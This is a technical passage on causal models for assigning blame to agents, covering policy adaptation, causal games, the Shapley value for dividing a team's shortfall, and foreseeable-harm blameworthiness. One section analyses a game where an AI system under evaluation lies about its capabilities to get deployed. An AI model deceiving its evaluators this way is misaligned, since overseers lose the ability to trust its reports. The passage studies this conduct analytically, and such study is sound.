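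P\*(Y\* = y\* | Y = y, X = x, X\* = x\*) = P(Y = y\* | X = x\*).

To find out what the model might have said, we just run it on the new prompt. Replaying the logged numbers would give a single answer, but that answer would depend on how the software turns numbers into tokens. As the earlier example of segments on a line showed, reordering the outcomes can change it. Gumbel-max methods instead favour counterfactual outputs close to the actual one. According to Beckers, this helps when comparing models, but not when looking for a small change to a prompt that would have led to a very different output.

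### Blaming an agent that acts at random

Suppose the semi-autonomous car's assistant ignores a signal and the car hits an obstacle. If braking would have prevented the crash, the assistant's failure to brake is a but-for cause on either view, because forcing it to brake overrides its random policy. The views differ about earlier acts that influenced the assistant.

Suppose the assistant brakes on 95% of early signals and 80% of late ones. A technician sets the detector to signal late, the assistant drives on, and the car crashes. If a single hidden draw, uniform between 0 and 1, decides whether the assistant brakes, the draw must have been above 0.8. An early signal would have made the assistant brake if the draw was below 0.95, so the late setting was a but-for cause with probability 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. In Beckers's semantics, an early signal would have had a 95% chance of making the assistant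 brake, and there is no further fact about whether it would have braked. The late signal certainly counts as a cause, because the assistant might have braked on an early one.

Now suppose the technician chose the early setting and the assistant still drove on. With a single hidden draw, a late signal would not have helped. Under Beckers's definition, however, the early signal is a cause of the crash, because the assistant might have braked on a late one. It would be strange to blame the technician for choosing the safer setting. Cases like this show why the definition needs to take probabilities into account, an extension Beckers plans to make.

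The choice also affects the degree of blame. Suppose again that swerving and braking each lead to a crash half the time. With separate hidden draws, swerving causes a crash only when the car would crash if it swerved but not if it braked. This has probability 1/4, so the degree of blame for swerving is 1/4. In Beckers's model, swerving is a cause of every crash that follows it. If we give it a degree of responsibility of 1 for each crash, its degree of blame is 1/2. The two models give the same probability of a crash and the same probability that braking would have prevented it, but Beckers's model assigns twice as much blame.

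## Policies that change when the situation changes

In most of the examples so far, agents could react to a change, but they kept the same policies. That assumption is right for a finished product, but often wrong for a driver who gets used to a new car or an assistant whose manufacturer retrains it. The situation affects their policies, so a causal model needs a variable for each policy as well as for each action.

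### A better detector and a less careful driver

Suppose there is an obstacle on every trip, and a driving assistant misses 10% of the obstacles. The driver can monitor the road, which always prevents a collision but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 5. A collision is a loss of 100. Without monitoring, the expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10, so the driver monitors and there are no collisions.

Engineers then cut the miss rate to 1%. If the driver's policy stays the same, there are still no collisions. But the expected loss without monitoring is now only 1, so a driver who knows about the improvement will stop monitoring, and the car will hit an obstacle on 1% of trips.

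The driver is better off, because the expected loss per trip falls from 5 to 1. Other people may not be better off, and if each collision causes them a loss of more than 400, the total loss is higher with the better detector.

### Causal games

The causal games of Hammond and colleagues can represent this kind of adaptation. A causal game has chance variables (whether the assistant misses the obstacle), decision variables (whether the driver monitors) and utility variables (the driver's losses). An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. The game specifies probabilities for the chance and utility variables but leaves the decisions open. Once we choose a policy for every agent, the game becomes an ordinary causal model.

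Each variable in the game then gets a *mechanism variable*, which represents how its value is determined. For a chance or utility variable, this is a set of parameters, such as the miss rate or the utility lost in a collision. For a decision variable, it is the agent's policy. Arrows between mechanism variables show what each policy depends on. The driver's policy has arrows coming from the miss rate, the utility lost by monitoring and the utility lost in a collision. These arrows can form cycles, because two agents may adapt to each other.

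Much work on causal models assumes that one mechanism in a system can change without affecting the others. This assumption is reasonable for the law that relates altitude to temperature, but it fails for agents. Kenton and colleagues warn that methods based on it may not suit data from systems that contain agents.

The game also needs an assumption about how agents settle on their policies. A *rationality relation* lists the policies an agent might adopt, given the values of the other mechanism variables. The usual choice is a best response, meaning a policy with the highest expected utility given everyone else's policies. For the driver, the relation is then:

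- If the miss rate is above 5%, monitor.
- If it is below 5%, don't monitor.
- If it is exactly 5%, monitor with any probability, because both options cost 5.

The last case shows why this is a relation and not an equation. At a miss rate of 5%, the model allows any collision rate from 0 to 5% and gives no basis for choosing one over another.

A *rational outcome* is a set of policies, one for each agent, each allowed by that agent's relation. If each agent makes one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are the game's Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

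### More than one equilibrium

Hammond and colleagues use a job market as their main example. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system receives data on whether the worker went, but not on whether the worker is lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker, while going to university reduces the worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker.

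This game has three kinds of equilibrium.

| Equilibrium | Worker's policy | Hiring system's policy | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes | Never goes to university | Hires every non-graduate, and graduates with any probability | 5 |
| Some go | Goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hires every graduate and 80% of non-graduates | 4 |
| Everyone goes | Always goes | Hires every graduate, and non-graduates with a probability of at most 60% | 3.5 |

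The payoffs do not determine which equilibrium occurs, so Hammond and colleagues answer a question about a game with a set of values, one for each rational outcome that fits the evidence. If we learn that a worker went to university, we can rule out the equilibrium where nobody goes. The worker's expected payoff is then either 4, if only hard workers go, or 3.5, if everyone goes. If we learn that the worker's *policy* is always to go, the only possible value is 3.5.

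We can also ask whether a claim is true in every equilibrium or in at least one, or report a quantity's highest and lowest values across the equilibria. An act may be a but-for cause of an outcome in one equilibrium and not in another. An investigator who cannot tell which equilibrium the agents were in has much the same problem as one whose log is incomplete. But an incomplete log usually comes with probabilities for what is missing, whereas someone has to add probabilities for the equilibria because the game does not include them.

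### Changes before and after agents settle their policies

A change to a causal game can come before or after the agents settle their policies. If it comes after, we change an ordinary variable and keep the policies. If it comes before, we change a mechanism variable and work out the rational outcomes again. In symbols, the answer to a question about the probability of x after an intervention I is the set

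{ P^π(x_I) : π ∈ R(M_I) },

where R(M_I) contains the rational outcomes of the changed game. For a change that comes after, these are the same as in the original game.

"Before" and "after" refer to what the agents know when they settle on their policies, not to the order of events. If engineers secretly fit the better detector, the driver keeps monitoring and there are no collisions, no matter how long ago they fitted it. If they announce it, collisions rise to 1%.

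In the job market, suppose someone forces a worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge. In equilibria where some or all workers go, the hiring system hires graduates, so the worker's expected payoff is 3.5. In the equilibrium where nobody goes, the hiring system may treat graduates in any way, because no graduates apply in that equilibrium, so the forced worker's expected payoff could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. But if the firm knows in advance that the worker has to go, its best response is to hire the worker, and the expected payoff is 3.5 in every equilibrium.

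Hammond and colleagues also apply the method to British home insurance. Insurers charged existing customers more than new ones, and the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed to ban the practice, expecting customers to be better off on average. In a simplified model with two firms and real market data, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers £244 before the ban. If the firms know about the ban when they set their prices, one charges everyone £288 and the other £250. The average customer's benefit, which is the value of the policy minus its price and any cost of switching, falls from £52 to about £23.

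Prices rise because 28% of the customers in the model never switch, so the firms profit from overcharging them even if some of the others leave. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, both firms charge £224 and the average benefit rises to £72. An analysis that kept the firms' pricing policies fixed would miss both effects.

### Counterfactuals when policies can change

For counterfactuals, we again need a hidden random draw for each variable. Hammond and colleagues use a separate draw for every policy an agent might adopt, as well as for every information state. How an agent's randomness turned out under one policy therefore tells us nothing about how it would have turned out under another. The usual three steps become:

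1. For each rational outcome that fits the evidence, update the probabilities of the hidden draws.
2. Make the change. If it comes before the agents settle their policies, find the new rational outcomes.
3. Solve the altered model for each possible pair of an actual and a new rational outcome.

Suppose a car's better detector misses an obstacle, and the driver, who has stopped monitoring, crashes. Would the crash have happened with the old detector? If we swap the detectors for this trip only, the driver still isn't monitoring, so the crash is certain if the old detector misses everything the new one misses, and has a probability of 10% if their misses are independent. But if the car had always had the old detector, the driver would have been monitoring and wouldn't have crashed. So installing the better detector was a but-for cause of this crash if the driver's policy adapts, and may not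 have been if it doesn't.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that an agent may deserve some blame if it makes a change that leaves another agent with only one rational response, and that response causes harm. The engineers fit this description because the driver's only best response to a 1% miss rate is not to monitor. But the driver also gains from the improvement, so the engineers have a better defence than someone who removes a safety feature to save money.

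Step 2 is also harder if the game has several equilibria. In a country where everyone drives on the left, driving on the right would be just as good if everyone did it. Suppose we want to know which side people would have driven on if parking had always been more expensive. Under what Hammond and colleagues call the *simplicity principle*, we work out all the policies again, so people might have driven on either side. Under the *closest possible world principle*, we keep every policy that the change does not affect, so they would still have driven on the left.

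The second answer is clearly better here, because the price of parking has nothing to do with which side people drive on. Hammond and colleagues provide an algorithm for it, but mostly use the simplicity principle, which is easier to compute and closer to earlier work on models with cycles.

### When learning falls short of a best response

The assumption that agents choose best responses is strong, both for people and for trained agents. A rationality relation can also describe agents that settle for less, for example by allowing any policy whose expected payoff is within ε of the best.

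Suppose the driver accepts any policy within 1 of the best. When the assistant misses 10% of obstacles, the driver may skip monitoring on up to 20% of trips, so the collision rate is between 0 and 2%. When the assistant misses 1%, the driver may monitor on up to 25% of trips, so the collision rate is between 0.75% and 1%. With this small relaxation, we no longer know whether the better detector leads to more collisions or fewer.

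A relation does not have to describe sensible behaviour. Hammond and colleagues mention agents that act at random or choose the worst option. For a trained system, the relation could list the policies that training tends to produce in each environment. An investigator with access to the training process could estimate the relation by retraining the system many times under different conditions, though this would be expensive for a large model.

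Kenton and colleagues interpret mechanism variables in a similar way. They imagine an agent that faces the same situation repeatedly. A change to a mechanism lasts for every round, so the agent can learn from it, and we measure its policy once learning has settled. A change to an ordinary variable is made after that point and lasts for only one round. Measuring the policy exactly would take infinitely many rounds.

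Sometimes learning never settles on a policy, as with the agent described earlier that kept switching between left and right. Then there is no final policy to put in the model, and the answer depends on when we look. Hammond and colleagues note that an older framework, settable systems, may be better for questions about the learning process, because it includes the agents' algorithms explicitly.

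### The adaptation test for agency

Kenton and colleagues use mechanism variables to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A profit-maximizing firm, for example, would charge a different price if its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

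The same kind of experiment can show what an agent wants. In one example, a mouse stands on an icy floor between two squares, and the right one usually has cheese. If we repeatedly put the cheese on the left, the mouse learns to go left. It also changes direction if the ice usually makes it slip the wrong way. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a way to get cheese.

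The result of the test depends on what we count as part of the system. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would go on using it in the same way. The thermostat alone is not an agent under this definition. The thermostat together with its designers is, since they would have designed it differently for such a heater. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer changes generally fails the test, while the training process that produced it passes. (A system that can read about a change and respond to it sensibly might pass without retraining.)

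The test helps to distinguish an act, the policy behind it and the training behind the policy as possible causes of an accident. Suppose a manufacturer trains a driving assistant in a simulator where drivers always brake for obstacles. Braking when the driver is already braking reduces the assistant's reward, so it learns to ignore obstacles. On a real road, a distracted driver fails to brake, the assistant does nothing, and the car crashes. If the simulator had included distracted drivers, 70% of training runs would have produced a policy that brakes.

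| What we change | What stays the same | Probability that the crash would not have happened |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant brakes on this occasion | Its policy and training | 1 |
| The assistant gets a policy of braking for every obstacle | Its training | 1 |
| The simulator includes distracted drivers | The training algorithm | 0.7 |

The failure to brake was certainly a but-for cause, while the choice of simulator was a but-for cause only with probability 0.7. This holds even though the assistant failed the adaptation test, because a cause doesn't have to be an agent. The test does show that more distracted drivers on the road would not have changed the finished assistant's policy, although more of them in the simulator probably would have. Whether to blame the manufacturer depends on what it knew, or should have known, about real drivers.

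Training can also respond to things that its designers meant to exclude. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommendation systems from pushing people towards extreme views. The system is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. This is meant to remove the system's incentive to change users' opinions. But if the model was built from past users' clicks, it reflects how recommendations changed those users' opinions. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would be different, and so would the policy. By the adaptation test, the system may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

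If a human and a robot share the same goal, the method assigns all their decisions to one agent, so we cannot use it to determine which team member to hold responsible. It can also miss an agent whose action affects its own payoff only through other agents' responses to its policy. The results depend on which variables we include. For example, if we leave out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like the mouse's goal.

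### When agents disagree about the game

Hammond and colleagues assume every agent knows the game's parameters. But a driver may not know the detector has improved, and agents can be wrong about what others want or believe. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends the models to such cases. A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, is like a causal game except that its arrows don't have to represent causes.

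An *incomplete-information MAID* consists of a set of agents and a set of possible games, one of which is the true game. Each possible game S contains an ordinary MAID and, for each agent i, a probability distribution P_i^S that gives the agent's beliefs about which game is true. Because these beliefs are about games that themselves include beliefs, even two games can represent an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. The only condition is that agents know their own beliefs, meaning that P_i^S gives probability 1 to the games in which agent i's beliefs are P_i^S. The epistemic states used to define blame were also distributions over possible situations, but here each situation includes every agent's beliefs.

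In the paper's example, a human evaluates an AI system and decides whether to deploy it. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. It knows which it has, and reports either high or low. Its payoff is 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human is testing whether the system is honest, but the system thinks the human is testing for dangerous capabilities.

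| | True game | Game the AI system believes in |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | The system's capabilities and its report | Only the report |
| Human's payoff is 1 for deploying | An honest system | A system with low capabilities |
| Human's payoff is −5 for deploying | A dishonest system | A system with high capabilities |
| Human's payoff for not deploying | 0 | 0 |

The human knows which game they are playing and what the system believes. The system is certain that they are playing a different game and that the human thinks so too.

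Most research on games with incomplete information assumes a common prior, meaning that the agents start with the same probabilities and disagree only because they have since learned different things. A common prior is impossible here because the system gives the true game probability 0 in both possible games. A common prior would also have to give it probability 0, but the human is certain that this game is true.

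Nash equilibrium also works badly. The human's policy has to cover situations that only the AI system believes can arise. The human is certain that these will never arise, so any behaviour in them counts as a best response, including choosing at random. In one equilibrium, the system always reports low capabilities while expecting the human to decide at random, although it has no reason to expect this.

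Foxabbott and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the chain of beliefs ends after a few steps and we work backwards from the end:

1. The system thinks that the human expects honest reports. A human who expected this, and saw only the report, would deploy the system if and only if it reported low capabilities.
2. The system's best response is therefore always to report low capabilities.
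3. The real human predicts this, sees the system's true capabilities, and deploys it only if the report is true.

A system with high capabilities therefore lies, and the human does not deploy it but would have if it had told the truth. The lie is a but-for cause of the decision not to deploy. The system's false belief about the test is also a but-for cause if the system would have settled on an honest policy after learning what the test was for. If its policy is already fixed and does not use such information, telling the system the test's purpose just before the test makes no difference. Foxabbott and colleagues define policies and solutions for these games but not interventions, so these causal conclusions rely on the distinction between changes made before and after agents settle their policies.

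The method works only if agents never face a situation they had considered impossible. It also depends on the belief at the end of the chain. Suppose the system instead thinks the human expects it always to lie. Such a human would deploy it only if it reported high capabilities, so it would always report high capabilities. The 90% of systems with low capabilities, rather than the 10% with high capabilities, would then lie and not be deployed.

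## Blaming agents whose policies are only estimated

An investigator who has only an estimate of an agent's policy may blame the agent more than it deserves. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021) study this problem for teams of agents that share a goal and can all see the full state of the world. They judge a team by its average performance rather than by a single accident.

### Dividing a team's shortfall

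Let J(π) be the team's average performance under a joint policy π. If the agents actually follow π^b, and the best possible joint policy is π\*, the team's shortfall is

Δ = J(π\*) − J(π^b).

As in the earlier car fleet example, Δ_S is the most that a group S could improve the result by changing only its members' policies.

Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, can move a crate only if both lift. A lifts on 90% of attempts and B on 50%, independently of each other. They succeed on 45% of attempts, so the shortfall is 0.55. If A always lifted, they would succeed on 50% of attempts, so Δ_A is 0.05. If B always lifted, they would succeed on 90%, so Δ_B is 0.45.

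Triantafyllou and colleagues compare several ways of dividing the shortfall, including these four:

- *Marginal contribution* blames each agent for what it could have improved alone. A gets 0.05 and B gets 0.45.
- The *Shapley value* averages what an agent adds over all orders of joining. A gets ½ × [0.05 + (0.55 − 0.45)] = 0.075, and B gets 0.475.
- The *Banzhaf index* averages what an agent adds to each possible group of the others, with equal weight for every group. With two agents, it is the same as the Shapley value.
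- *Average participation*, their own proposal, splits each group's Δ_S equally among its *pivotal* members, then averages over all groups with at least one member. An agent is pivotal if it adds something to at least one group. A gets ⅓ × (0.05 + 0.55/2) = 0.108, and B gets 0.242.

Only the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index distribute the whole shortfall here. Marginal contribution leaves out 0.05, because on 5% of attempts neither robot lifts and neither could have made the attempt succeed alone.

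Marginal contribution can also assign too much blame. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two autonomous vehicles that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have stopped one vehicle with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4, and either one stopping would have prevented the crash. These figures add up to 1.2, but braking by both would have reduced the probability of a crash by only 0.88. The Shapley value divides this 0.88 into 0.64 for the first vehicle and 0.24 for the second. Both behaved in the same way, but the one with better grip gets more blame because its braking was more likely to prevent the crash.

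Blame assigned by dividing a shortfall does not depend on whether anyone broke a rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of a driver who runs a stop sign and could not have avoided the resulting collision. The other driver was within the speed limit but would probably have avoided the collision by speeding. Judged only by results, the law-abiding driver deserves more blame. They acknowledge that this is a common objection to their approach, which they see as a complement to judgment based on rules.

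### When an improvement increases blame

A method for assigning blame should ideally meet these four requirements:

- **Efficiency:** The total blame equals the shortfall.
- **Symmetry:** Two agents that make the same difference to every group get the same blame.
- **Invariance:** An agent that makes no difference to any group gets no blame.
- **Performance monotonicity:** If an agent switches to a policy that is at least as good for the team, and the others don't change, its blame does not rise.

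Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can meet all four. Suppose A and B each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns 0.9 if either chooses 1. Otherwise, it earns 2 if either chooses 2, and nothing if both choose 0.

At first, both choose 0, so the shortfall is 2. Either agent could have removed the whole shortfall by choosing 2, so symmetry and efficiency require each to get a blame of 1. Now A switches to 1, and the team earns 0.9 whatever B does. Since B can no longer improve the result, invariance requires B's blame to be 0, and efficiency requires A to take the whole remaining shortfall of 1.1. A's blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though A improved the team's result.

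Accepting this outcome would give an agent that wants to avoid blame a reason not to improve, though we could defend the outcome by arguing that A alone is at fault, since A's new choice stops B from helping.

Unlike the Shapley value, marginal contribution satisfies performance monotonicity, but it assigns a total blame of 4 for the original shortfall of 2. Average participation does not satisfy efficiency, and it lowers A's blame from 1 to 0.73 when A switches. However, it guarantees performance monotonicity only if the same agents remain pivotal, and here B stops being pivotal. If choosing 1 earned the team 0.1 instead of 0.9, A's switch would raise its blame to 1.27.

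The same problem appeared in a simulation where one agent steered through a grid with penalty squares and a supervisor could override its moves for a small penalty. The supervisor's policy was optimal for its model of the steering agent, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy. Marginal contribution and average participation gave the supervisor the least blame when its model was correct, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

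A supervisor that trusts its partner too much, and so rarely overrides it, can get less blame than one that judges its partner correctly. A likely reason is that, in the Shapley value formula, half of the supervisor's blame depends on how well its policy would work with a perfect steering agent, and overriding such an agent is always a waste.

### Policies known only within a range

Instead of a single estimate, an investigator can use an uncertainty set, which contains every policy consistent with the data. For each state of the world, it gives a range of possible probabilities for each action, based for example on confidence intervals. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the true policy is in the set. They then consider two requirements for blame under uncertainty:

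- **Validity:** The total blame is never more than the true shortfall.
- **Blackstone consistency:** No agent gets more blame than it would if everyone's policy were known.

The second requirement is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The requirement is stricter than validity because it protects each agent separately.

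Suppose the investigator estimates that A lifts on 80% of attempts and B on 50%, and knows that each estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth. A's true rate is therefore between 0.7 and 0.9, and B's is between 0.4 and 0.6. If A lifts with probability p and B with probability q, their Shapley values are

β_A = ½(1 − p)(1 + q) and β_B = ½(1 − q)(1 + p).

The investigator could use the point estimates in these formulas, or the best-performing plausible policies, which give the team the smallest shortfall consistent with the data. A more cautious rule is to find each agent's minimum blame separately over all the plausible policies.

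| Method | Rates used (A, B) | Blame for A | Blame for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True policies | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| Point estimate | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Best plausible policies | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Minimum blame | 0.9, 0.4 for A's blame; 0.7, 0.6 for B's | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

The point estimate breaks both requirements. It doubles A's blame, and the total is more than the true shortfall.

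Using the best plausible policies guarantees validity but not Blackstone consistency, since A's blame is still slightly too high. An agent's Shapley value rises when its partner is more reliable. If B lifts more often, A's failures ruin more attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Assuming the best plausible policy for B therefore increases A's blame.

The minimum-blame rule satisfies both requirements but leaves a quarter of the true shortfall unassigned. Its results also don't describe any possible team, because the rule calculates A's blame as if B lifts on 40% of attempts and B's blame as if B lifts on 60%.

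The minimum-blame rule can break symmetry too. Suppose both robots lift on half of all attempts, but the investigator knows A's rate exactly and B's only to within 10 percentage points. Both should get equal blame, 0.375 each, but the rule gives A 0.35 and B 0.30. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that if the estimated scores differ from the true ones by at most ε in total, the properties of the original method still hold to within 2ε.

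None of these guarantees applies if the true policy is outside the uncertainty set. If the investigator had concluded that A lifts on 75% to 85% of attempts, even the minimum-blame rule would have given A too much blame.

Finding the exact minimum is difficult for larger problems. In their experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a simpler calculation that finds the extreme values of each part of the formula separately. This still never assigns too much blame, but it assigns even less than the exact minimum does. For the robots, it gives B a blame of 0.28 and A a blame of −0.02, which in practice means no blame for A.

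### More blame or more robustness

Another set of simulations used a graph with an upper and a lower level, where four agents choose a level at each step. In one experiment, the agents had weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the team earned a reward if the total weight of those who chose the lower level reached a threshold. All four agents always chose the upper level. The experiment used four different thresholds, which required at least one, two, three and four agents, respectively, to switch levels for the team to earn the reward.

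We can work out the total blame under each method by checking which groups of agents reach the threshold.

| Weight required | Fewest agents who must change | Marginal contribution | Banzhaf index | Average participation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 2 | 0% | 125% | 33% | 100% |
| 9 | 3 | 0% | 75% | 13% | 100% |
| 10 | 4 | 0% | 50% | 7% | 100% |

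*Total blame as a share of the shortfall.*

Marginal contribution is useless when the agents have to coordinate, because no agent can improve the outcome alone. The Banzhaf index assigns too much blame in one case and too little in the others. Average participation never assigns too much blame, but it assigns little when success needs many agents.

The researchers then tested the methods with uncertain policies in the grid and the graph. This time, the graph rewarded the team for splitting equally between the levels. The point estimate usually gave some agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The minimum-blame version of the Shapley value never gave any agent too much, but the total blame it assigned fell as the uncertainty grew. It also took longer, about 92 seconds in the graph simulation, compared with 4 seconds for the best plausible policies and 2 for the point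 estimate.

When the researchers also applied the cautious approach to the other methods, the scores from average participation stayed closest to those it gives when policies are known. The Shapley value was less accurate by this measure but assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was fairly small.

These results suggest a trade-off between assigning a lot of blame and being robust to uncertainty. Robustness alone is not a good goal, since a method that never blames anyone is perfectly robust. Average participation assigns less blame to begin with, but that does not seem to be the only reason it is robust. For the two robots, its exact minimum scores are 0.097 for A and 0.19 for B, which is 18% less in total than with known policies, while the total for the Shapley value falls by 25%.

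Marginal contribution does poorly partly because the experiments use a simpler calculation. Its exact minimum scores for the robots are 0.04 and 0.28, but the simpler calculation would give 0 and 0.16.

### The cost of blaming too little

Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that blaming agents too little can encourage bad behaviour. This matters most if agents consider blame when choosing their policies. Mu and Najib model such agents, which weigh their expected reward against their share of responsibility. Such an agent will take more risks if it expects an investigator to underestimate its blame.

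The minimum-blame rule is meant to protect the innocent, but it also rewards agents, or the companies that build them, for being hard to observe. Suppose B's records are so poor that an investigator can only estimate that it lifts on between 10% and 90% of attempts. Its blame then falls from 0.34 to 0.085, although it is as unreliable as before. The investigator could avoid this by assuming the worst about any agent whose operator withheld data, but that approach would no longer satisfy Blackstone consistency.

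Averaging over the plausible policies does not solve the problem. If every rate in the two ranges is equally likely and the rates are independent, the average Shapley values are 0.15 for A and 0.45 for B, the same as with the point estimate. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) shows how to calculate the variance of a Shapley value as well as its average. The investigator could at least see from the variance that A's score is unreliable.

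It may be better to report the full range of possible scores. For the robots, A's blame is between 0.07 and 0.24, and B's is between 0.34 and 0.57. The ranges do not overlap, so B deserves more blame whichever plausible policies are the true ones. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also reports ranges, but uses the Shapley value to measure how much each input contributes to a model's prediction. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to failures in teams of language-model agents, reporting a range of steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability.

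If the range is too wide to be useful, the investigator can look for more evidence. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) proposes a method for judging whether an agent was trying to reach a particular result. The method compares the agent's policy with the best and worst possible policies for reaching that result. If this evidence is not enough, it generates more by analysing counterfactual situations. As with the car's driving assistant, this requires access to the agent's policy after the accident.

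### Agents that can only be tested from outside

To calculate a shortfall, we need to know the best possible policy. This is easy for the two robots, but nobody knows the best possible policy for a large language model. Researchers therefore compare such agents with something else, and this choice can change the result completely.

For example, *MACIE* (2025) defines a group's value as the outcome when only its members are active. If an inactive robot never lifts, neither A nor B can achieve anything alone, so the Shapley value splits their 45% success rate equally, giving each 0.225. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't show that B is responsible for most of the failures. With many agents there are too many groups to test, so *MACIE* estimates the scores from a random sample of groups.

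*COSAC* (2026) needs only a batch of recorded runs. It assumes that the team's reward is a sum of separate contributions from the agents' actions, and estimates them all with a single regression. With enough data on the two robots, the regression would show that the success rate would rise by 0.05 if A always lifted and by 0.45 if B always lifted. These are the robots' marginal contributions, so the method again does not account for the attempts on which neither robot lifted.

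*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to test a language-model agent's contribution to its team: removing the agent, asking another language model to predict what would happen without it, replacing its underlying model, and giving it a better prompt. The tests gave different results about which agents mattered. Removing agents assigned most of the credit to those that the team could not run without, such as a coordinator, whereas replacing their models spread the credit more evenly.

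Asking a language model to predict the result of removing an agent takes little compute but is unreliable. In PlanCraft, a planning task based on the game Minecraft, 30–52% of the predictions were wrong. In most of the errors, the model predicted that the team would succeed when it failed. More capable models were not consistently more accurate.

Lu and colleagues also compared the Shapley value with changing one agent at a time, which is like marginal contribution. The two methods often ranked the agents similarly, but the Shapley value used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens. The rankings differed for a team where two agents had the same role. Removing either one made little difference, so changing one agent at a time made both seem unimportant.

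Giving an agent a better prompt is the test closest to a shortfall, because it measures how much the team would gain from an improved version of the same agent. It was also the most useful test for deciding which agent to improve. The team succeeded on 48.0% of tasks on average when the researchers improved the prompt of the agent that ranked highest on this test, compared with 44.2% when they chose the agent by a method based on removal. But the test only compares an agent's current prompt with the best one the researchers found, so an agent may get little blame because nobody has yet found a way to improve it.

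## Foreseeable harm and available alternatives

A team's shortfall does not depend on whether its agents could have known which policies were best, or on what they would have had to give up to follow them. But we rarely blame people for harm they could not have foreseen, or could have prevented only by sacrificing themselves.

### Raising the probability of harm

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include both considerations in their definition of blameworthiness. Suppose an agent did a, could have done a′ instead, and φ is a bad outcome. The definition first measures how much a raised the probability of φ:

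δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr([A ← a]φ) − Pr([A ← a′]φ)).

The probabilities come from an epistemic state held before the act. The definition then reduces this number if a′ would have cost the agent more than a, for example in effort, danger or distress:

db_N(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N.

Here c is the expected cost of an action, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value over all the alternatives. Whoever applies the definition must choose N, and the larger N is, the less cost matters.

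For example, suppose Bob can save Tom only by giving up his own life, and he does nothing. Doing nothing raises the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but if the cost of dying is close to N, Bob's blameworthiness is close to 0.

Having a better alternative does not make an agent blameworthy for everything that happens. In another example, six people will die if an agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would not help five of them but would cut the sixth person's chance of dying to 20%. If pulling the lever has no downside and the agent does not pull it, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five.

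Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, this measure does not depend on a definition of actual cause, so it avoids some of the odd results described earlier. For example, the bodyguard who knew that nothing would help has a degree of blame of 1/2 but a blameworthiness of 0.

However, the measure can also excuse people who seem guilty. Suppose two snipers hit a victim at the same moment, each certain that the other would fire. Each has a degree of blame of 1/2 but a blameworthiness of 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result in a puzzle that comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, while Black stands ready to make Jones shoot Smith if Jones doesn't use the poison. If Jones is certain that Black would succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for the death is 0. They reply that such certainty is unrealistic, and that Jones still intended the death. (In their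 framework, an agent intends an outcome if, roughly, it would have acted differently had its act made no difference to that outcome.)

### Groups that could have coordinated

The problem is worse in large groups. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do. None could have changed much alone, so each has a blameworthiness close to 0, although the group is clearly to blame.

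Their solution is to ask what a group could have achieved by coordinating, and at what cost. Let E₁ be the actual epistemic state, and let E₂ be one that the group G could have brought about, for instance by installing sensors to detect overfishing. The group's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value, over all possible E₂, of

max(0, Pr₁(φ) − Pr₂(φ)) × [N − max(c(G, E₂) − c(G, E₁), 0)] / N.

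If the fishermen have no common language, coordinating is so hard that their blameworthiness as a group is close to 0. If they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, it is high. The Shapley value then divides the group's blameworthiness among its members, so 100 identical fishermen with a group blameworthiness of 0.9 each get 0.009.

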